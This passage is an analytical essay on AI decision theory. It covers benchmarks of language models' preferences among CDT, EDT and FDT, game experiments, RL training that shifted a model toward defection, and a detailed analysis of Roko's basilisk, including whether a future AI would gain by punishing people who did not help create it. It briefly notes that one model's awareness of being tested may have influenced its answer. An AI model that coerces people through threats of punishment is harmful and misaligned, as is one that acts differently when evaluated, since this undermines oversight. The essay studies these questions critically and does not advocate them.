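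DTBench's developers have since calculated the correlation between capability and a preference for non-CDT answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. It was 0.97 among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's and about 0.8 across all companies. Leaving out Anthropic lowers the overall figure only to 0.78.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that capability causes the preference, because among Anthropic's leading models the preference also has a correlation of 0.97 with release date. Anything that changed steadily from one release to the next, such as the choice of training text, could produce the same pattern. Anthropic's result about extra computation is useful because it compares a model with itself, which avoids this problem. But when DTBench's developers looked for a similar effect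 in the newest models, they found the data too noisy to interpret, because extra thinking barely improved the capability scores.

Alternatively, all models may lean towards EDT equally, with stronger ones making fewer mistakes in applying it. The developers tested this by comparing capability and attitude questions about the same scenario. Fewer mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because between models that understood a scenario equally well, the one with the better overall score was still more likely to side with EDT on it.

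### EDT or FDT?

An FDT agent that took DTBench would look like a strong supporter of EDT, because most of the attitude questions involve predictors or copies, where the two theories agree, and the scoring has no separate category for FDT. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on that model, the developers explain that the dataset contains very few problems like the smoking lesion and does not assume that EDT forbids smoking in them. A few questions resemble Parfit's hitchhiker or counterfactual mugging, where FDT differs from ordinary EDT because FDT is updateless. One of the developers adds that she knows of no case where FDT and an updateless form of EDT very clearly recommend different actions.

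Models usually name a logical decision theory when asked directly which decision theory is correct. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, an August 2026 research note, asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this question 100 times each, and both answered FDT every time.

Anthropic found a similar preference in Mythos 5's written reasoning on the attitude questions. In 102 transcripts, the model explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT and EDT give the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT gives the same answer as CDT, and it chose that answer in 10. Mythos 5 therefore chose the answer it attributed to FDT in 100 of the 102 transcripts, compared with at most 92 for EDT.

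One of those 12 transcripts suggests that the match may also have arisen because the model was repeating an answer it had learned from a paper. The question was a version of the termite letter, with a $150 million scandal in place of the termites and a demand for $100 million. Mythos 5 explained correctly that paying would not prevent a scandal. It then recognized the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they recommend refusing, and noted that "no" was the expected answer. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being in a test may have influenced its answer.

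A preference for FDT also explains little of how Opus 4.7 departs from EDT. After excluding some questions with confounding features, the developers counted 17 on which the model did not fully agree with EDT's answer. They think FDT gives the same answer as EDT on 13 of these, so the model was departing from both theories. In one of them, it chose the equivalent of not smoking in the smoking lesion problem, where FDT recommends smoking. Ordinary EDT differs from both FDT and updateless EDT on only two of the 17.

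### Where the preference might come from

The models' preference may come from LessWrong, whose users have written about these problems at length. In a 2013 survey of the forum, people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem outnumbered those who would take both by about nine to one. Among professional philosophers surveyed in 2020, the largest group, about 39%, would take both. The models' answers look more like the forum's. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal survey of seven leading models from early 2026, found that all seven would take one box. The six that also answered the smoking lesion problem would all smoke.

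Some models call the predictor "Omega", its usual name on LessWrong, which suggests the same thing. Other companies' models could have picked up the habit by learning from Claude's output. A more capable model would probably also remember more of a niche literature, which could produce the trend without any improvement in judgement.

The same survey includes a test that separates a familiar answer from the reasoning behind it. Its author asked the models whether they would still take one box if the $1,000,000 became $1,001. DeepSeek V3.2 assumed that the predictor was 99% accurate and calculated:

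- One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99.
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01.

It switched to taking both boxes, as did Kimi K2.5. Grok 4 arrived at about the same figures but still took one box. The author describes Grok's choice as more principled, but it is hard to see which principle supports it. With these stakes, EDT and FDT recommend taking one box only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time, and CDT never recommends it. Grok seems to have followed the famous answer rather than any of these theories.

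Models may also give the answer they think their audience wants. A commenter on the Kimi note observes that people who bring up FDT tend to be fans of it. Perceived expert opinion can instead push models toward taking both boxes. In one informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes under the default wording but one box when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers. Deference to academics would then hide some of the preference for one box. A model can also apparently name FDT as the correct theory every time and still give CDT's answer to the problem that FDT's supporters discuss most.

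The explanation that would matter most for a superhuman AI is that better reasoners recognize CDT's flaws. The results on extra computation and overall capability fit this explanation, but they also fit a model that has absorbed one side's arguments and becomes better at reproducing them. A cleaner test would use a strong model that had never seen LessWrong's arguments, or at least present the problems in unfamiliar language. For now, the training text seems sufficient to explain most of what researchers have observed, though better reasoning may also contribute.

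### What models do in games

A model's choices in a game are better evidence of how it makes decisions than its opinions about theories. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play one-round prisoner's dilemmas. They told each model how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled every decision ten times. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected practically every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%.

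A simple calculation can produce a switch like this. A model that treats the score b as the chance that the other player will make the same choice also needs an assumption about what that player does otherwise. Most often, the models assumed defection. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, cooperating is then worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when b is above 50%. In a few cases, the models assumed that the other player would do the opposite of whatever they did, which raises the threshold to the familiar 75%.

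In their written reasoning, the models treated their own payoff as important throughout and rarely considered total welfare, which suggests that altruism was not their main motive. At high scores, up to 96% of the reasoning included "superrationality", the idea that players who think alike will reach the same conclusion and should choose accordingly. This is close to how an EDT or FDT agent reasons about its copy.

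But two models behaved differently. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at a score of 100%, usually because it treated the other player as independent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. Both are small models, so their results are weak evidence about their developers' best systems.

The cooperative models also responded to cues that should not have mattered. Three of them often cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that represented only random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described differences between the players instead of similarities. An agent that followed EDT or FDT would respond to how strongly the two players' choices were connected. These models seem to do that to some extent, but they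 also seem to respond to whether the prompt resembles a problem in which the clever answer is to cooperate.

### Training a model to defect

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts each task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The Kimi note describes an experiment on whether RL could move a model towards CDT.

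The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The other player was always another instance of Kimi with the same prompt. In one version, two market vendors each decide whether to hold the standard price or slash it. If both hold, each gets 1, and if both slash, each gets 0. If only one slashes, that vendor gets 2 and the other loses 1. In some other versions, a lone defector gets 10 instead of 2.

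For each prompt, Kimi made 16 attempts. The experimenters scored each attempt by its average payoff against the others in its group, then reinforced it according to how far it was above or below the group's average. With a large group in which a share q cooperates, the expected scores are:

- Cooperating: q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1.
- Defecting: q × 2 + (1 − q) × 0 = 2q.
- Group average: q × (2q − 1) + (1 − q) × 2q = q.

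A defector therefore scores exactly 1 more than a cooperator whatever the value of q. If 90% of attempts cooperate, for example, a cooperator gets 0.8, a defector gets 1.8 and the average is 0.9. Training makes defection more likely, and as q falls, the average score falls with it, until everybody defects and gets 0. Training compares the two actions as a CDT agent would, because it scores each attempt with the behaviour of the rest of the group held fixed.

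EDT less clearly recommends cooperating here, because language models choose their words partly at random and two instances of Kimi can give different answers. If Kimi knows that it always makes the same choice in this situation but doesn't know which, its own choice reveals its copy's, so cooperating is worth 1 and defecting 0. If it instead considers every cooperation rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, cooperating once raises its estimate of its copy's rate only to 2/3, and defecting lowers it to 1/3. Cooperating is then worth 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 and defecting 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so an EDT agent defects.

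With the vendors' payoffs, an agent that chose its cooperation rate q as a policy would still pick 100%, because its average payoff is q. But if a lone defector gets 10, the average is 9q − 8q², which is highest when the agent cooperates about 56% of the time. Some readers of the note who favour logical decision theories thought FDT would probably recommend defecting in this set-up too. So a move towards defection was not always a move towards CDT.

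More surprisingly, the training changed Kimi's opinions. After 70 training steps, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when asked which decision theory was correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers switched from favoring EDT to favoring CDT, and 2 switched the other way. Kimi had learned something more general than to defect in this game, since only 3 of those 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor and 8 involved several parties.

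Its new opinion was not very stable, though. When the experimenters asked whether cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy was irrational, Kimi answered "yes" in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 after. But when they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same problem, it answered "no" all 20 times, both before and after training. In its reasoning for those answers, it seemed to conclude that cooperation was rational after all.

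The experimenters designed the training to produce this effect as efficiently as possible, and they think companies are very unlikely to train their models on games that so directly mirror the prisoner's dilemma. More ordinary tasks with several agents could have a similar effect, and companies may train on those much more, but the pressure towards CDT would probably be weaker and less consistent. Training aimed at a model's decision theory might also easily override that pressure. The experimenters have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

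### How far the result generalizes

Theorists had anticipated the behavioural part of this result. According to the Kimi note, a 2021 proof covers RL agents that learn the value of each action and explore enough, in settings where rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as the action it takes. If such an agent settles on a policy, that policy is characteristic of CDT, in that every action the agent takes must be the best available, assuming that others expect it to follow that policy. In some environments, no such agent can settle on a policy.

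For example, suppose that in Newcomb's problem the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box equals the model's current rate of taking one box. That rate is the same for every attempt in a batch, so attempts that take both boxes earn $1,000 more on average. Training reinforces them, the rate falls, and the box is full less often. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies taking one box as the optimal strategy in environments of this kind, so the training leads away from the policy that would earn the most.

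Developers can avoid this by rewarding agents for their combined payoff. Two copies of Kimi would then score 2 when both cooperated, 1 when one did and 0 when neither did, so training would favour cooperation. The experimenters say in the discussion of the Kimi note that companies probably use such rewards to train teams of agents.

How a developer evaluates actions could matter too. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (2019) points out that building an AI raises the question of how to implement a decision theory, as well as which one is right. For example, an AI evaluator might score each action by the result it expects after seeing the action. In Newcomb's problem, it would expect the opaque box to be full whenever the agent took only that box, so it would reward taking one box.

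Companies want their agents to work well together, so they have a commercial reason not to train them to defect. One reader of the Kimi note replied that working well together requires only son-of-CDT, the successor that a CDT agent would build. Another thought training for cooperation would more likely strengthen EDT or FDT, because models already associate those theories with cooperating with a copy. The second view seems more plausible for today's models, because RL mostly strengthens patterns a model already produces. But a simple rule such as "do what my developer would want" could also make copies cooperate, and it would not cover dealings with strangers.

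RL tends to favour CDT, but the strongest models are moving away from it. A DTBench developer suggests this is because companies have not yet done much of the relevant multi-agent training. Another possibility is that the models' behaviour is moving towards CDT while their stated opinions move away from it. The Kimi result makes this less likely, because that model's opinions followed its behaviour, but it is only one model. Tests of what the strongest models do when cooperation really leaves them worse off would help show which explanation is right.

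### From current models to a superhuman one

These results undermine the idea that capability alone will lead an AI to a logical decision theory. Kimi K2.6 had already learned the standard arguments, but a short course of training changed which side its answers supported. If a superhuman AI develops from systems like these, its initial decision theory could depend on training choices that developers made for unrelated reasons.

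A superhuman AI might later reconsider what its training taught it. One reader of the Kimi note suggested telling the trained model about its training, to see whether it would regard the change in its view as an illegitimate influence and return to its earlier one. This would test, on a small scale, the claim that reflection leads an agent to the right theory whatever theory it started with. But a model that changed its answer might simply be returning to the opinion it had learned first.

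Current models provide some evidence about which decision theory an AI would hold when it first modifies itself. The son-of-CDT result applies to agents that use CDT to judge their own rewrites, and most leading models neither endorse CDT nor always follow it when they face a copy of themselves. A successor to them might therefore have no reason to disregard dependences that arose before its first rewrite. But nobody knows whether a model that recommends one-boxing in a chat about Newcomb's problem would apply the same reasoning to changes in its own code.

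Extrapolating the trend doesn't help much either. Fable 5 already scores 98% on DTBench's capability questions, which leaves almost no room for them to distinguish a superhuman system from a current one. Only a handful of the benchmark's attitude questions test whether an agent would stick to a policy after learning that doing so can no longer benefit it. A model also loses nothing by choosing "pay the driver" from a list of answers, whereas an agent that carried out a threat after it had failed would have to give up something it wanted.

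## How do threats against people in the past depend on the theory?

The best-known threat of this kind comes from a post by a LessWrong user called Roko, published on 23 July 2010. He argued that a future AI might punish people who had not done enough to help create it. The AI would not need to contact them, because they could work out in advance what it would do. Few people accept the argument, and under most decision theories an AI would have no reason to punish anyone for a past choice.

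### What Roko argued

Roko was writing about a superhuman AI that would act, as Yudkowsky had proposed, on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The earlier such an AI existed, the more people it could save from dying. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about threats to humanity's survival but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. Some of these people would foresee the punishment and give more. He thought the AI would be especially likely to target those who had considered this possibility, because they were better able to predict the punishment.

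Roko called such punishment unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian". According to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the LessWrong-critical site RationalWiki, he imagined the AI punishing simulations of people, which it could do even if the people themselves had died long before.

Roko meant his post as a reason not to build an AI of this design, as the LessWrong contributor Rob Bensinger explains in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). Retellings of the post often describe it instead as an appeal for donations, similar to Pascal's wager. When a commenter objected that such threats would bring the developers an angry mob rather than more money, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. He wanted a design that could not use "negative incentives" on people who were trying to help.

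Roko also suggested that worried donors could escape the threat by buying a lottery ticket and firmly intending to donate any winnings. He reasoned that, under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of the buyer would win and so would meet the AI's demand.

### The ban and the misreport

Yudkowsky replied with an angry comment, deleted the post within about four hours, and banned the topic from the forum for roughly five years. The argument later became known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because reading it was supposed to endanger the reader.

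Other commenters promptly rejected the argument, as Bensinger points out, but the ban then stopped them from explaining why. Many outsiders nevertheless took the ban as proof that LessWrong's users believed the argument. RationalWiki became the main source for several years, and in 2014 the magazine *Slate* described the forum's users as "freaked out". Yudkowsky has since written that it never occurred to him that Roko might be right about this kind of AI. He deleted the post because he feared that some unknown variant might work, and because he saw no benefit to anyone in reading it. He later called the deletion a huge mistake.

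In a 2016 survey of the forum's current and former users, 1,469 people answered a question about whether the argument was correct. Of these, 72% said it was incorrect, 23% said it was correct but that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 5% simply said it was correct. Eight of the 75 people in that last group had also said they did not know what the argument was.

The idea did distress some people, however. Roko mentioned in his post that someone at the institute now called MIRI had terrible nightmares about it, and Yudkowsky wrote in his deletion notice that the post had harmed some readers psychologically. *Roko's basilisk* reports that some people suffered badly even though they were fairly sure the idea was silly. But of the 804 people in the 2016 survey who said they had spent some time worrying about the argument, 711 had worried for no more than an hour.

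### Threats that have already failed

Most commenters objected that the AI would have no reason to carry out its threat. This is an old problem with threats in general. Suppose a bakery warns a newcomer that it will sell bread at a loss if she opens a shop in the same street. She opens one anyway. The bakery can now share the market and make $30,000 a year, or start a price war and lose $20,000. The threat has already failed to keep her out, so carrying it out would only cost the bakery money. If she can work this out beforehand, the warning will not deter her.

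Threateners have several ways around this. The bakery might fight to discourage other newcomers who are watching. Before she decides, it might sign a contract that makes backing down cost more than a price war, and show it to her. Or its owner might be known for a bad temper. All of these work because someone learns about them before deciding.

An AI can't use these methods on someone who lived in the past. By the time the AI exists, she has already decided whether to help create it, so it can't show her a contract or build a reputation in time to affect her decision. It could punish her to influence people who are still alive, and a CDT agent might do so if it expected to benefit. But this would be an ordinary threat against those people, and it would not bring the AI into existence sooner.

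In 2014, Yudkowsky called this lack of motive the most obvious obstacle to Roko's argument. He also admitted that it is not decisive, because the theory that formalizes it most directly is CDT. If an agent has reason to cooperate with its copy even though its choice cannot cause the copy to cooperate, perhaps it also has reason to carry out a threat even though doing so cannot cause anyone to have complied.

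### Alice and Bob

LessWrong's reference page on the argument sets it out with two agents. Alice lives first and can help Bob, an AI that will exist later. Filling in the steps, the argument needs all of the following:

1. Alice thinks it likely enough that Bob will exist.
2. She can do something for Bob that she would not otherwise do, such as helping to create him sooner.
3. Bob will be able to find out what she did, and to do something that she wants to avoid.
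4. Alice can predict Bob well enough that whether she expects punishment depends on whether he would really punish her.
5. Bob treats that dependence as a reason to punish, and still does so once he knows that she refused. This is the premise that needs a logical decision theory.
6. The prospect of punishment makes Alice sufficiently more likely to comply.
7. Bob's goals do not rule out punishing her, and the gain outweighs the cost by his own standards.

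If Bob follows CDT, the fifth premise is false. He regards Alice's choice as independent of his own, so he won't use any resources to reward or punish her for it. Alice can see this if she knows how he makes decisions, so she has nothing to fear from him.

If Bob follows TDT or UDT, he can reason that Alice in effect has a copy of his program in her head. LessWrong's page compares them to copies playing a prisoner's dilemma. The comparison is rather loose, because copies use the same procedure to make their own choices, whereas Alice only has a model of Bob's procedure. If her model would have predicted punishment whatever he was really like, he gains nothing by being an agent that punishes.

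The fifth premise also requires that Bob *chooses* to punish because it serves his goals. If his developers programmed him to punish people like Alice and published the code before she decided, she could predict the punishment, but Bob's decision theory would be irrelevant. The threat would come from the developers, who would be alive at the same time as Alice and could influence her in the ordinary way.

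The seventh premise is doubtful for the AI that Roko had in mind. Yudkowsky denied that an AI could be "friendly" if it tortured people or threatened to, because most people's values forbid this. He wrote that he would build a different AI if he expected a design to behave that way. Roko would presumably reply that an AI that only adds up costs and benefits might accept a terrible act if it prevented enough deaths. But Yudkowsky's objection concerns the AI's values, and an AI with worse values could still lack a motive for such acts if its decision theory didn't provide one.

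### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let B be what Bob gains if a person complies, and c what it costs him to punish someone who does not. Let P1 be the chance that a person complies if Bob really has a policy of punishing, and P0 the chance if he doesn't. Per person, the two policies are worth:

- Punish those who refuse: P1 × B − (1 − P1) × c.
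- Punish nobody: P0 × B.

So punishing is the better policy only if

(P1 − P0) × B > (1 − P1) × c.

The left side counts only the people whose behavior a real policy would change. P0 includes those who would have helped anyway and those who would have complied out of fear even if Bob did not intend to punish anyone. The right side counts everyone who refuses.

Suppose B = 1000, c = 1 and P0 = 0.010, so one person in a hundred helps without a real policy. If the policy raises compliance to P1 = 0.012, Bob gains 0.002 × 1000 = 2 per person from the extra help and loses 0.988 × 1 = 0.988 from punishing, for a net gain of 1.012. If it raises compliance only to P1 = 0.0105, he gains 0.0005 × 1000 = 0.5 and loses 0.9895, for a net loss of 0.4895. The policy breaks even at a P1 of about 0.011.

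Among 10,000 people, Bob gets 20 extra helpers in the first case and has to punish 9,880 people. In the second, he gets 5 extra helpers and has to punish 9,895. The threat fails against nearly everyone in both cases, and Bob comes out ahead in the first only because B is a thousand times c.

A benevolent AI would also have to include in c the harm to the people it punished, so the policy would be less attractive the more the AI cared about people. If that harm raised c from 1 to 10, compliance would have to rise from 1% to about 2% for the policy to be worthwhile.

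### The motive under each theory

The inequality compares policies as they look before Alice has decided. But Bob acts afterwards, when he knows she refused. If he treats that as settled, he loses c by punishing her and gains nothing, however large B is. His decision theory determines whether he may still count the left side of the inequality.

If Bob follows **CDT**, he treats P1 as equal to P0, because nothing he does can cause Alice to have complied. The left side is then zero, so the policy is never worthwhile as long as anyone refuses.

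**EDT.** Before Bob learns what Alice did, discovering that he is the kind of agent that punishes could be evidence that she foresaw it and complied. Once he knows that she refused, punishing her is no longer evidence of anything he wants, so an ordinary EDT agent would not do it. If Bob can commit to a policy of punishing refusal before he checks the records, however, adopting it might seem like good news about what they contain, just as taking only the closed box is good news about what is inside. But a superhuman AI would probably know a good deal about how people had treated it, if only from how soon it came to exist, and the more it knew, the less good news the policy could bring.

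**Son-of-CDT.** A CDT agent that rewrites itself still reasons causally about anything the rewrite cannot influence. Suppose Alice refuses in 2026, and Bob first runs in 2040 and rewrites himself that day. His successor might carry out threats against people who predict them after the rewrite, since the rewrite can affect their predictions. It would give no weight to Alice's prediction, because she made it before the rewrite.

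A CDT agent would not adopt TDT to make its own existence more likely, because nothing it does in 2040 can cause people to have built it earlier. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail, the CDT agent is the target of the threat, and it pays the blackmailer because it ignores the link between its choice and her earlier prediction. Ignoring the same kind of link also leaves a CDT agent with no reason to threaten people who lived before it.

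Bob could have a motive to carry out the threat if he thought he might be a simulation inside Alice's prediction, as some CDT agents facing Newcomb's problem might. But no human can simulate a superhuman AI in her head, so Bob would have little reason to think he was a simulation.

So even if every CDT agent that could rewrite itself did so, the process would not produce the agent that Roko's argument requires.

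**TDT.** A TDT agent holds its observations fixed unless they depend on its own output. If Alice predicted Bob accurately, her refusal depends on his output, much as the driver's decision to rescue the hitchhiker depends on the hitchhiker's output. This suggests Bob has a motive to carry out the threat.

But the driver nearly always responds to what she predicts, whereas most people in the illustration refuse regardless. Suppose Bob uses Alice's refusal to work out what kind of person she is, and that P1 is 0.012. If he expects not to punish, she is one of 9,900 people who refused, of whom 20 would have complied under a real policy. Punishing then looks worthwhile, because 20/9,900 × 1000 is about 2.02, while the expected cost is about 1. But if he expects to punish, she must be one of the 9,880 who refuse even under a real policy, so punishing her would gain nothing. In both cases, his conclusion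 contradicts the expectation he started from.

TDT has no agreed rule for resolving this circularity. *Roko's basilisk* points out that Yudkowsky's 2010 paper postponed a formal version of the theory.

FDT and UDT agents choose a policy without first taking the refusal into account, so they can use the whole inequality. If the policy is worthwhile overall, Bob punishes Alice while knowing that this particular punishment achieves nothing, just as an FDT agent takes the box with the bomb in it. But the agent in Bomb expects its policy to go wrong only about once in a trillion trillion times, while Bob expects his to go wrong with almost everyone.

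| Theory | How Bob treats the link between his policy and Alice's earlier choice | Motive to punish Alice after she refused |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Ignores it, because he cannot cause it | None |
| EDT | Could treat it as evidence, but only before he knows what she chose | None, unless he bound himself before finding out |
| Son-of-CDT | Ignores it, because she made her prediction before the rewrite | None |
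| TDT | May count it, if her refusal depends on his output | Unclear |
| FDT or UDT | Counts it, whatever he has since observed | Only if (P1 − P0) × B > (1 − P1) × c |

Even for FDT and UDT, the table gives a condition for punishing, not a prediction that Bob would punish anyone. If people ignore such threats, or cannot tell whether Bob would carry them out, P1 equals P0, so he has no motive to punish under any theory.

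### What the agent already knows

Bob also knows that he exists, which matters because his existence was most of what he wanted from Alice. *You're in Newcomb's Box*, an early LessWrong post, isolates this point. You can take two boxes containing $100 each, or only the second one. You then learn that a god called Prometheus created only people he predicted would take one box in this situation, and that his predictions were usually right.

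Taking both boxes gains you $100 and cannot undo your creation, and several commenters thought this settled the matter. One imagined a version in which Prometheus creates only people he expects to injure themselves badly rather than take a million dollars, and said he would take the money. Another calculated that even if most people choose as their creator expects, anyone making the choice can treat their own creation as certain. The post's author replied that, by the same reasoning, you would take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where you can see the million dollars. An agent that leaves the $1,000 in that problem does not treat something as settled just because it can see it.

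The same disagreement applies to Bob, though knowing that he exists and knowing that Alice refused affect his calculation differently. Suppose he treats his existence as certain but sets aside what he knows about Alice. She might still have helped by getting him built earlier or with more resources. If existing accounts for 900 of the 1000 units in B, she can influence only the other 100. With P1 at 0.012, the extra help is then worth 0.002 × 100 = 0.2 per person, much less than the 0.988 he would lose by punishing. If he also treats Alice's refusal as certain, he has nothing left to gain from her.

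Bob therefore has a motive only if he treats what Alice did as unsettled. TDT may let him do this by treating her refusal as something his own output determines, but that leads to the circle described above. The clearer way is to be fully updateless and choose his policy using beliefs that leave her decision open.

Bob may never have held such beliefs. A person facing counterfactual mugging can remember being unsure how the coin would land. But an AI trained on records of human history might have learned, before it could make any choices, that most people did nothing to help it. A variant of counterfactual mugging raises the same difficulty. The coin was tossed a million years ago, and if it had landed the other way, the predictor would have made the sky green. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody has ever held beliefs under which paying looked like a good bet. One LessWrong contributor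 argued in 2010 that an agent should therefore refuse to pay, but later changed his mind.

If he was right the first time, even an updateless AI might have no motive to punish people who lived before it, because the earliest beliefs it could go back to would already include their refusal. If he was right the second time, the AI would have to choose its policy as if it did not yet know whether it would exist. UDT allows this, but whether a real AI would start from such beliefs depends on how its developers built it, not only on whether it is updateless.

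## Could such an agent gain by carrying out the threat?

Suppose that Bob, the future AI, is fully updateless and treats Alice's earlier choice as still open. He has a motive to punish people who refused to help him only if actually punishing them, rather than just seeming likely to, brings him enough extra help to outweigh what he loses by punishing them. This condition is hard to meet, partly for reasons that apply to any threatener and partly because people today know so little about future AI.

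### Bluffing is cheaper

In a 2014 statement quoted on LessWrong's reference page, Yudkowsky raises an objection to Roko's argument that does not depend on CDT. If fear of punishment influences people at all, an AI does best when people believe the threat and it never uses resources to carry it out. He compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, where a player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, expecting cooperation in return. For Bob, defecting means punishing nobody, and Alice would need very strong knowledge of him to rule that out.

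The earlier illustration can be extended to show what Bob's real policy adds. As before, P1 is the chance that a person helps if Bob really would punish refusal, and P0 is the chance if he wouldn't. Let h be the chance that she expects punishment in the first case and f the chance that she expects it in the second. If expecting punishment raises her chance of helping by s, then

P1 − P0 = s × (h − f).

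Suppose that 1% of people would help anyway, that s is 0.1, that each helper is worth 1,000 to Bob, and that each punishment costs him 1. A frightening story about Bob convinces half of everyone who hears it, whatever he is really like, so h and f are both 0.5. P1 and P0 are then both 0.06, and the two policies are worth:

- Bluff: 0.06 × 1,000 = 60 per person.
- Punish: 0.06 × 1,000 − 0.94 × 1 = 59.06 per person.

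Bob has six times as many helpers because of the story, but he still has no reason to punish anyone. So widespread belief in the threat isn't evidence that an AI would carry it out.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a threatener can show it is serious by carrying out part of the threat in advance. Like the bakery's contract, this is no use to an AI that does not exist yet.

A better answer from supporters of logical decision theories is that bluffing fails against anyone who predicts accurately. If Alice can tell that Bob's policy is to bluff, his threat won't frighten her. Her predictions needn't be very good. If h is 0.51 and f is 0.50, P1 is 0.061 and P0 is 0.060. Punishing then gains Bob 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 per person and loses him 0.939, which leaves him slightly ahead. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a 2023 post by the LessWrong contributor Raemon, similarly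 argues against Yudkowsky that an AI might follow through even if doing so made cooperation only slightly more likely.

That reply is correct as arithmetic. It leaves open whether h is greater than f at all.

### What Alice would have to know

In LessWrong's example, Alice knows Bob's source code exactly and is certain that he will exist. If she knew less than this, she would still need to know how he makes decisions, what he wants, what he would lose by punishing, and what he believes about her ability to predict him. She would also need to know that no other part of his mind would overrule the decision to punish.

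A verbal description falls far short of this. Two possible AIs could both be superhuman, updateless and keen to have existed sooner, but differ in how they treat people who refused to help. One punishes them. The other punishes nobody, because it has worked out that those people couldn't tell it from the first. The description "a superhuman AI that follows a logical decision theory and wants to exist" fits both, so Alice will form the same expectation whichever one people eventually build, and h equals f.

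Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to become a target of this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. He said he was withholding other obstacles in case someone found a way around this one, so readers cannot evaluate them. Raemon likewise says that vaguely imagining a future AI does not count as simulating it, and guesses that a real simulation would take at least a planet-sized brain.

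Alice may not need a full simulation. Raemon also quotes Andrew Critch, who expects agents to rely on proofs about one another because proofs take much less computation. Two programs that simulate each other can get stuck, since each has to simulate the other simulating it. Results related to Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, let them reach a conclusion about each other in a few steps. But Alice would need premises about Bob to prove anything about him, and she has no code or design to take them from.

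Bob's own skill at prediction does not help him here. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes AI systems that predict humans perfectly but are opaque to them, and reports an argument that this benefits the humans, because only the humans can make commitments that the other side can verify.

### The short argument

A more serious reply is that Alice can ignore nearly all of Bob's mind. She only needs to understand the argument about whether Bob would gain by punishing, which is short enough for a person to follow. If Bob's decision rests on the same argument, her conclusion and his act are linked like the outputs of two calculators computing the same sum.

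Bob's calculation includes h and f, which describe how well people like Alice predict him. He may have a reason to punish, but only if their expectations respond to his real policy. The short argument is consistent with either case, and Alice can't find out which is true by going through it again, because if it convinces her that Bob will punish, it would also have convinced her if he were bluffing.

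A commenter on Raemon's post points out that understanding a decision theory, even deeply, is different from implementing it. Bob could work through the whole argument as Alice imagines and then decide based on something she never considered.

A defender of FDT might argue that some dependence remains, because if Bob's procedure had returned a different answer, Alice's rough version of it might sometimes have done so too. But FDT still lacks a method for evaluating such suppositions, so nobody can say whether the dependence is 1%, a billionth or nothing. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a given act, which is an ordinary possibility. The threat then looks weak, because if Bob had been the kind of agent that bluffs, Alice would have read the same description and drawn the same conclusion.

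### Is rough similarity enough?

Some people think that agents in distant parts of the universe could cooperate without communicating, because they reason in similar ways. These agents could not know each other's code either. If rough similarity is enough for them, it might seem to be enough for Bob and Alice.

The strangers need a stronger link than Bob does. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worthwhile only if the other player matches the agent's choice more than 75% of the time, whereas Bob needed a difference of only about one percentage point between h and f. But unlike Bob and Alice, the strangers face the same choice, so an agent that decides to cooperate has some reason to expect that others who think like it will also cooperate.

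Bob is deciding whether to punish, and Alice is deciding whether to help. Even if they reason alike, it isn't clear which of her choices corresponds to his punishing. An agent that chooses policies carefully might carry out its own threats and also refuse to give in to other people's. Alice would then be less likely to help if she reasoned like Bob, so his threat would gain him nothing from the people most like him.

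Two potential cooperators gain from understanding each other, so each has a reason to be transparent and to learn more about the other. Yudkowsky allows that two AIs might manage to cooperate if they knew enough about each other and had a strong motive to. But he asks why anyone would make a similar effort to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out the threat.

Another version of the reply doesn't require any similarity between Bob and Alice in particular. If a few people predict Bob slightly better than chance, and he can't distinguish them from everyone else, he might adopt one policy for the whole group. But a superhuman AI with detailed records could probably tell a person who had analyzed its decision procedure from one who had read about it online. Since a policy can assign different acts to different observations, Bob could reserve punishment for people whose choices really depended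 on it, and as far as anyone can tell, there are no such people.

### Opposite demands

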